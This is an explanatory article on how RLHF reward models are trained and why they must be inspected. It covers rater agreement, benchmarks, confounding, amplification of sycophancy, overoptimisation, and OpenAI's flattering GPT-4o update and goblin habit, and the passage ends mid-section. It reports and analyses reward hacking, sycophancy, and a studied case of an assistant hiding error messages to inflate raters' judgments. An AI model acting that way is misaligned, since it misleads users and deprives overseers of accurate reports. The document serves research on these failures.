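# Why reward models trained on human preferences need to be inspected for what they reward

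## How human comparisons become a reward score

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt (a user's question or request) and an answer, and outputs a single number, called the reward or score. Developers train it on records of people choosing between answers, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. They then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT and Claude were both trained with it.

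Reward models are trained on comparisons because most people find it hard to write down what makes an answer good but fairly easy to say which of two answers is better. Training a chatbot requires a score for every answer it tries, far more than people could supply, so the reward model scores the answers instead.

### From a choice to a trained chatbot

Much later work follows a recipe that OpenAI researchers published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how they turned GPT-3, a model that continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers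 contains six pairwise choices, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices.

In the last stage, the chatbot, which researchers call the policy, answered prompts from another set of 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a training algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. No person judged the answers at this stage. After this training, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

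The researchers also built in a brake. In its basic form, the quantity that the policy learns to raise is

score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model)

so an answer loses reward to the extent that the policy has become likelier to give it than the starting model was. The aim is to limit over-optimisation, which means pushing the score up past the point where it still tracks what people want. How hard the brake bites depends on β. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set it at 0.05 in their own training runs. At that setting, making an answer a hundred times likelier than it was at the start costs 0.23 points, and a gain of one point in score pays for that four times over.

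### One number in place of fifty thousand

Reward models start life as ordinary language models. Such a model converts text, layer by layer, into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and a last layer turns that state into a probability for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers take this last layer off and put on one with a single output. In the network of about seven billion parameters that Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, examined, the state has about 4,000 numbers. The old layer mapped them to some 50,000 probabilities, and the new one maps them to one score. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the new layer as

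r = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state at the end of the answer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The layer multiplies each number in the state by its weight and adds up the results. The list w is the reward direction, and a property of an answer can affect the score only by moving the state along this direction. Some designs are more elaborate, such as ArmoRM, an openly available reward model that has 19 outputs for different objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt.

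Everything below the last layer comes from the language model, though training on comparisons adjusts it. Riggs and Brinkmann suspect, without having tested it, that a reward model learns few new concepts and mostly uses those the language model already had. Results from Malik and colleagues also suggest this. They trained many reward models on the same preference data and found that those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known for mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than reward models ten times larger built on other families. A language model trained on much of the internet has concepts for flattery and bluster as well as for accuracy. If Riggs and Brinkmann are right, human comparisons mainly determine whether each concept raises or lowers the score, and by how much.

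### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual rule for fitting the score is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scored answer's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 point, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Chess ratings use the same formula with a different unit, so one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

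Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each recorded choice, the penalty is −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). Suppose the network scores answer A two points above answer B. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.13 and training changes the scores little. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 2.13, and training lowers A's score and raises B's.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored answer as scores of −6 and −7. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would change no predictions, because raters never compared answers to different prompts. A poem's score of 5 and a tax answer's score of 1 therefore don't show that the poem is better. The zero point is also arbitrary. OpenAI shifted its scores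 so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The size of a difference does matter, since doubling every score would raise a 73% prediction to 88%.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic checked whether the gap between two answers' scores matches how often people choose the higher-scored one. The match was close for a reward model trained only on comparisons about helpfulness. For one also trained on comparisons about harm, people chose the higher-scored answer slightly more often than the gap implied. Accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers scored high, because two good answers are harder to tell apart. A policy produces more of these high-scoring answers as training proceeds.

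### What developers meant the score to capture

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that was helpful (it helped users solve their task), honest (it did not make things up or mislead) and harmless to people and the environment. Bai and colleagues had the same aims and collected two sets of comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. For one set, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which marked the other reply as preferable. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

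These aims can conflict, since a refusal is often harmless but unhelpful. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on one set, it did much worse than chance on the other. OpenAI dealt with the conflict by ranking the aims. It put helpfulness first in the data used to train the reward model, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when contractors judged the finished language model.

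A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, with one of each pair marked as chosen, and it can base its score on anything that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. The labels do not include the intended criteria of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Riggs and Brinkmann wrote in 2024 that developers do not know which features a reward model uses. They said it would be good to verify that it rewards intended features such as these three, and that it does not reward deception or sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth). In their own search, they found a reward for telling users that they were right.

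Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the better answer 86% of the time, against a human average of 75% that another group had reported. Three errors stood out for their large score gaps, and all three followed the same pattern. In the worst, someone asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the responder admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other answer explains the Electoral College fluently but gives the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second far higher. People had written that answer, whereas the training data held only text from language models, so the researchers thought unfamiliarity might explain the mistake. Even so, this was a failure of honesty in a reward model with good overall accuracy.

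### How often raters agree

A reward model can be no more consistent than the people whose preferences it learns, and they often disagree. Random choices would produce 50% agreement, at least where raters cannot declare a tie. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who had contributed no training data, agreed on 77.3%. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. *HREF* (2024), a test of instruction following, had four people judge each pair of answers and reports average agreement of 67%, with a range from about 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task. Harmlessness seems easier to agree on than helpfulness. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed on 86% of comparisons about harmlessness and 70% of those about helpfulness.

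Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned only the quirks of individual contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained on the choices of four groups and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by contractors in the fifth group. This small drop suggests that the score reflects tastes the contractors shared.

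Whether 72% accuracy is good depends on how the raters' disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, 73% agreement would mean that no model could predict their choices more than 73% of the time. But if every pair split raters about 84 to 16, two raters picked at random would also agree 73% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time. OpenAI's reward model could therefore have been close to the best possible or as much as 12 points short of it. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot settle which, because a predicted 73% may mean that most people firmly prefer A and a minority firmly prefers B, or that everyone finds the two nearly equal.

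### What benchmark accuracy measures

Agreement with raters is an imprecise measure, so developers also test reward models on comparisons with a settled right answer. The best known of these tests is RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four answers and gets credit if it gives the one right answer the highest score, so guessing earns 25%. The right answer is mostly determined by checks, such as a program that tests whether an instruction was followed, rather than by a vote on which answer people like.

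| Domain | Prompts | What earns credit | Score of the top model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Scoring an accurate answer above inaccurate ones | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Finding the answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Finding the one correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Favouring compliance or refusal where each is appropriate | 96.7 |
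| Focus | 495 | Scoring an on-topic answer above ones that miss the request | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Scoring all correct answers above all wrong ones, with little difference among the correct | 81.2 |

The top model, a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1, ahead of much larger general-purpose models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. None of the six domains compares a flattering answer with a frank one.

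RewardBench 2 scores are a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, where a chatbot produces N answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward score. Across 113 reward models, with N at 16, the correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. The benchmark is a much weaker guide to results in RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models and found that those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave about equally good results. Some top scorers did little for the policy, chiefly when they came from a different base model than the policy did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had earlier found that, among the leading reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with poorer results after training. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary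 but not sufficient for good RLHF.

### Where reward models are used now

Developers no longer rely only on reward models trained on human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers reward correct answers directly. For open-ended tasks, many now write a list of criteria (a rubric) and have a language model (an LLM judge) grade answers against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the separate grades are combined into one reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) calls training on checked or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage in making a model.

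Automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify, while learned reward models apply almost anywhere but are opaque, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies human preferences and rubrics as the two dominant sources of supervision where no automatic check exists. Anyone can read a rubric, but in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (March 2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI argue that rubrics are limited because developers calibrate them against only a small set of human preferences, whereas reward models learn from millions of judgments. They describe reward models as the predominant mechanism in RLHF, and they translated two of their own into rubrics to find out what those models rewarded.

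The Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models for the model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before grading, for the rest. The policy network also serves as the generative reward model, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

NVIDIA also moved to generative reward models but still relied mainly on human choices. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) learned from human preference data to write out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, score each for helpfulness and then rank them. NVIDIA says in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) that it made the change because generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones and so reduce reward hacking, in which a policy raises the score without doing what the score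 was meant to measure. In October 2026, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported that RLHF was still the main training for the model from which its chatbots learn conversation. The company had collected new preference data for this, and it now averages grades over the items of a rubric, so the two approaches have partly merged.

The older scalar design is also still in use. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) notes that scalar reward models lead RewardBench and a similar test, RM-Bench, but calls their scores opaque and prone to surface bias. A generative reward model at least produces reasons that a person can read. But in NVIDIA's version the training target is still the answer that people chose, so raters' liking for confident or flattering answers can enter the score too.

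## Why accurate prediction does not show that the right things are rewarded

A reward model can predict raters' choices well without rewarding the qualities that led to those choices, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose raters always pick the correct answer of two, and that in 90% of pairs the correct answer is also the more confident one. A reward model that scores only confidence then predicts 90% of the choices and gets the other 10% wrong, because the incorrect answer is more confident in those pairs. A test on new pairs from the same source gives 90% again, because the correct answer is the more confident one just as often there.

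Inconsistent raters make the problem harder to notice. If they pick the correct answer 75% of the time, whatever its tone, a reward model that scored correctness perfectly would match 75% of their choices, and one that scored only confidence would match 70%. A developer who measured an accuracy of 72%, about what OpenAI reported for InstructGPT's reward models, could not tell from that figure which kind they had.

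### When training settles on the wrong feature

Training may reward confidence more than correctness even in the first example, where correctness predicts every choice and confidence predicts only 90%, because the result depends on how well the network can detect each. The network can detect confidence from the wording, but detecting correctness may take knowledge it lacks. Suppose its guess about which answer is correct is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to tone. The best possible Bradley-Terry fit then adds the log-odds of the two clues. The more confident answer gains log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, and the one that seems correct gains log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4 points. When these are different answers, the confident one scores 0.8 points higher. More data of the same kind would not change this, because these weights already give the best prediction. The answer that seems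 correct would score higher only if the network's guesses were right more than 90% of the time.

The strength of the correlation between irrelevant and relevant features also matters, and a weak correlation may do little harm. For a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites an analysis that traces reliance on an irrelevant feature to the average bias towards that feature in the data and its correlation with the relevant features. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to call a search tool on mathematics problems because of an irrelevant cue in the prompt. The habit was clear when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples and largely vanished at 70% and below. Those agents were policies, not reward models, and the threshold may differ elsewhere.

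Correlated features seem to be normal in preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that reward models typically rely on several such features, each of which carries some information about quality. It names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be correlated with length.

### Accurate reward models that taught the wrong behaviour

The most direct test of the confounding argument is *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), in which Tien, He and colleagues used simulated robots and three tasks with a known formula for the true reward. They used the formula to label more than 52,000 pairs of robot movements, and trained a reward model for each task on the labels. Then they trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

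| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward was higher for failing robots than for successful ones, so the reward was at fault, not the robots' training. In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model had learned a signed distance, which keeps improving as the spoon passes the mouth, so holding the spoon behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding the patient. Few comparisons covered that position, and the test pairs came from the same recordings. In the reaching task, performance improved drastically when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint angles.

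Language models show a pattern similar to that of robots with only a handful of inputs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. On other data, their scores diverged. During RLHF on a summarisation task, the reward models' scores agreed substantially less when their underlying language models came from different pretraining runs. The human preference comparisons had not fully determined what to reward, so chance differences in pretraining influenced it.

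*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of failure "Causal Goodhart". Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper's robot tasks, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model was correct on 83% of unfamiliar pairs for placing an object but only 54% for picking one up, where guessing would give 50%.

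### How training amplifies a small tilt

A slight reward for flattery would matter little if the policy became only slightly more flattering, but the effect can be far larger. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm that β multiplies in the RLHF penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. For any set of scores, a single policy achieves the highest average score after the penalty:

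new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". At this optimum, the score minus the penalty is the same for every answer, because otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another could still improve the policy. An answer that scores one point more therefore has a penalty one point larger, so its probability has grown by a further factor of exp(1/β).

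Suppose a starting model gives sycophantic answers 10% of the time, and a reward model scores each of those answers one point higher than the other answers.

| β | Factor by which the odds of a sycophantic answer grow | Sycophantic answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | almost 100% |

Only the ratio of the gap to β matters. At β = 0.05, which Malik and colleagues used, a gap of just 0.1 points also raises the share of sycophantic answers from 10% to 45%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the sycophantic answer 52.5% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, and the scale of scores differs between reward models, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how any particular chatbot will behave.

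Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general rule. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. At the optimum, its share of answers changes by

covariance of (sycophantic or not, exp(score / β)) ÷ average of exp(score / β)

where both quantities are computed over the starting model's answers. Sycophancy grows if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. When training is light (β is large), the rule reduces to a comparison of averages. If p is the starting share of sycophantic answers, the change is roughly p × (1 − p) × the gap in mean score ÷ β.

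The factor p × (1 − p) is small when the starting model rarely agrees with falsehoods, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe. But its safety also depends on how hard it is trained. If the model starts out agreeing with falsehoods 0.1% of the time and the gap is one point, that share rises to only 0.7% at β = 0.5 but to 13% under the harder training at β = 0.2.

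Under heavier training, rare answers with extreme scores can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every sycophantic answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally much more. If one correction in a hundred scores 3, sycophantic answers still score 0.97 points higher on average. Starting from 10% of answers, the sycophantic share rises to 14% under lighter training (β = 0.5) but falls to 0.05% under heavier training (β = 0.2), because the rare high-scoring corrections then outweigh the rest. A few very high-scoring flattering answers would have the opposite effect. The average gap is therefore a reliable guide only to the early direction of training.

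The gap in average score between agreement and correction comes from the raters. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will on average score agreement above correction exactly when the log-odds of their choosing agreement are positive on average. Raters can choose agreement most of the time without meeting this condition. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower than that of correction.

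Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own prompts, because raters who share the mistake in the prompt will favour the answer that repeats it. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers to their own prompts.

### How common the tilt is

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap by adding pressure from the user to factual questions. Some prompts suggested an answer ("I think the answer is ... but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged the chatbot's first reply ("Are you sure?"). For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user's view and 64 after being told to correct it. The researchers scored all 128 with publicly available reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

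Each of the three reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The models favoured the correction on most prompts, so an overall average would have hidden this large minority.

The measured gap also predicted how optimisation changed sycophancy. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling with a separate language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

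The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in more than agreement. An answer written to support the user may sound warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or the strength of sentiment. Some of the gap may therefore be a reward for tone. This weakens the claim that the reward models reward agreement itself. It matters less for the prediction about best-of-N, which holds regardless of which feature produced the gap.

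By the same mathematics, a policy can improve slowly even when the reward model is accurate and rewards nothing wrong. This happens when the answers the policy is likely to give all get nearly the same score, even if they are ranked perfectly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes that minimum time ten times longer. It also proves, for a simplified policy, that training can be arbitrarily slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, which may be why Malik and colleagues found that some top-scoring reward models did little for policies built on a different base model. A disappointing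 result after RLHF is therefore not proof that the reward model rewards the wrong features.

### Whether the KL penalty prevents the damage

Developers use the penalty to keep the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model learned, where its errors should be small. A real danger lies further out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. They called its score the gold reward and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. As they optimised against a small model, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in gold reward followed

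d × (a − b × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak.

Gao and colleagues also showed that ordinary random error could not explain the fall. If the small model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the score but never turn down. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold reward was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

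Later work puts a limit on what more data can do. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified setting that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond a divergence of about log M, further optimisation has no information left to exploit. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward followed the square root of log M closely. Five hundred times as many comparisons raise that quantity by only about 40%.

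Both experiments leave out the problem of flattery because they define the gold model's score as the truth. They can therefore detect only failures to copy the gold model. If the gold model itself rewards flattery, a more flattering policy counts as an improvement.

How well the penalty can protect a policy depends on how common extreme errors in the score are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true usefulness plus an error. If extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed") and unrelated to usefulness, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful, provided usefulness has no upper limit. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies can get an enormous score by occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer, while barely differing from the starting model and being no more useful.

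Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrated, but found none worth exploiting. Using the most overrated string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. This is good evidence that the penalty can keep a policy away from rare, overrated answers. But the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be unrelated to usefulness, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate this condition.

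In the worked example, the starting model already flatters one user in ten, so the policy can learn to flatter much more often without moving far from that model. Raising the rate from 10% to 45% takes a KL divergence of 0.4, and raising it to 94% takes 2.0. Ordinary best-of-16 sampling produces a divergence of 1.8. If every flattering answer outscored every other answer, best-of-16 would return a flattering one 81% of the time, because 16 samples usually include at least one. A KL penalty strong enough to prevent this increase in flattery would also prevent most of the improvement that developers want from RLHF.

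### Errors that raters cannot see

Raters may also fail to recognise the better answer. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a false date, which nobody checks. If the date doesn't affect raters' preferences, they will choose each answer half the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula will give both the same score. If the date makes the answer look more precise and 60% of raters prefer it, the false answer will score about 0.4 points higher. A reward model could still learn to penalise such errors by generalising from the ones raters did catch, but penalising only the errors raters notice would fit the comparisons just as well.

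*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what an AI did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages. If the log does not mention a program, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer a log that does not mention the program to one that shows a failed installation. With enough such comparisons, the policy that earns the most reward is one that suppresses error messages.

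Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes raters overestimate it by more than they would overestimate the best policy, so it earns more reward. The opposite fault is overjustification, where a policy gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating it. An assistant might fill the log with detail that the user does not want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that the policies RLHF favours must have at least one of these faults if they differ from the truly best policies and what the rater sees depends only on what happened.

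The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater who reasons sensibly from what is visible. Its reward model already predicts the rater perfectly, so better accuracy would not fix the problem. When confidence and correctness are confounded, a developer can look for test pairs in which the more confident answer is wrong. That does not work here because the labels themselves are wrong, and a test labelled by the same people would repeat the mistake.

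Knowing exactly what raters overlook does not always solve this either. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Comparisons can therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a reward model could fit the comparisons perfectly while giving a very high reward to success with suppressed errors. Lang and colleagues tried correcting for the rater's limited view in four small simulations. Standard RLHF produced the wrong behaviour in all four, and the corrected version produced the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those three to luck. The correction also required precise knowledge of the rater's beliefs, which no developer has.

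These deliberately tiny examples show what can happen, but not how often. Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which RLHF led language models to mislead evaluators who had limited time. The risk should grow as chatbots do more work that users never read, such as long programming sessions or searches.

### Sycophancy without a reward for agreement

A reward model that doesn't reward agreement may still not produce a frank chatbot. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) gives a reason to think so, using a mathematical model with no reward for agreement. In it, a company advertises how reliable its chatbot is, but the chatbot may be less reliable on the user's topic. The company chooses how the chatbot turns its estimate into an answer, and it wants the user to believe that the chatbot is as good as advertised.

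If the user never checks answers, or checks them at a constant rate, the chatbot's best policy is to exaggerate. A reliable source relies more on its evidence than on what the user already believed, so its answers tend to be further from the user's view. A less reliable chatbot imitates it by moving its own answers further from that view. In one worked example where the user checks a quarter of all answers, the chatbot exaggerates every estimate by 19%.

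The result changes if users check mainly the answers that surprise them. A check tends to expose the weaker chatbot, so answers close to the user's view become safer. In the same worked case, if the share of answers checked rises from zero for unsurprising ones to a quarter for surprising ones, the chatbot shifts about 85% of its estimates towards what the user already thought. Sycophancy fades if the chatbot is nearly as good as advertised, or if it knows almost nothing about the topic. In the second case, its honest answers would be so close to the user's view that they would reveal how little it knows.

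Cheng and Reshidi conclude that this incentive would remain even if training stopped rewarding agreement. Their argument is theoretical, uses no data from chatbots, and applies only to the extent that developers tune a chatbot to look reliable. Something close to that can happen when companies train on users' ratings. OpenAI partly blamed such training for the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Raters, like the users in Cheng and Reshidi's model, may look up only the claims that surprise them. They would then catch errors in answers that contradict them but miss errors in answers that agree with them, and the reward model would learn from those choices.

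## What flawed reward signals have done to chatbots

OpenAI has published accounts of two faults that it traced to the rewards used in training ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the chatbot flatter its users, and later models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. Both faults reached the public, which shows that a flawed reward can get past a large developer's checks. But product releases come with few experimental controls, so other researchers have studied the problem in models whose training or beliefs they could change. All these investigations examined trained models or single reward signals after the fact, and none inspected a whole reward model before a developer used it in training.

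### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Complaints began right away. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. A week after the release, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

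OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the chatbot behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

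A modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer half a point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it a full point above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower overall. If that share falls to 60%, it scores 0.1 points higher. By the amplification formula, with β at 0.05, a model that starts out flattering in 10% of its answers would end up flattering in 0.2% of them in the first case and 45% in the second. A new signal can therefore reverse the result even when the old one still works as before.

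Thumbs ratings could also encourage flattery for two reasons. Users rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be stronger in that case. Users also usually rate an answer on their first reaction, before they have acted on the advice. In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

None of the company's checks stopped the release. Its automated tests gave generally good results, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs ratings, the same kind of data as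 the new reward signal, so a model trained to earn thumbs-ups could be expected to do well in them.

OpenAI says some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. However, three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

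Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March one. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March update's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

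The rollback leaves little doubt that the update made the flattery worse, but it does not show whether the thumbs signal or another change was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams reached the firmer conclusion that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

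The ratings may have recorded users' tastes accurately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and that users were protesting, partly because they found its replacement cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day by then, so the protesters may not have been typical.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), but nobody found this especially alarming.

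With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more common still, and this time there was a clue to their origin. The "Nerdy" personality, one of those ChatGPT users could choose, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The system prompt for this personality asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference. Because the habit had grown from one model to the next, OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

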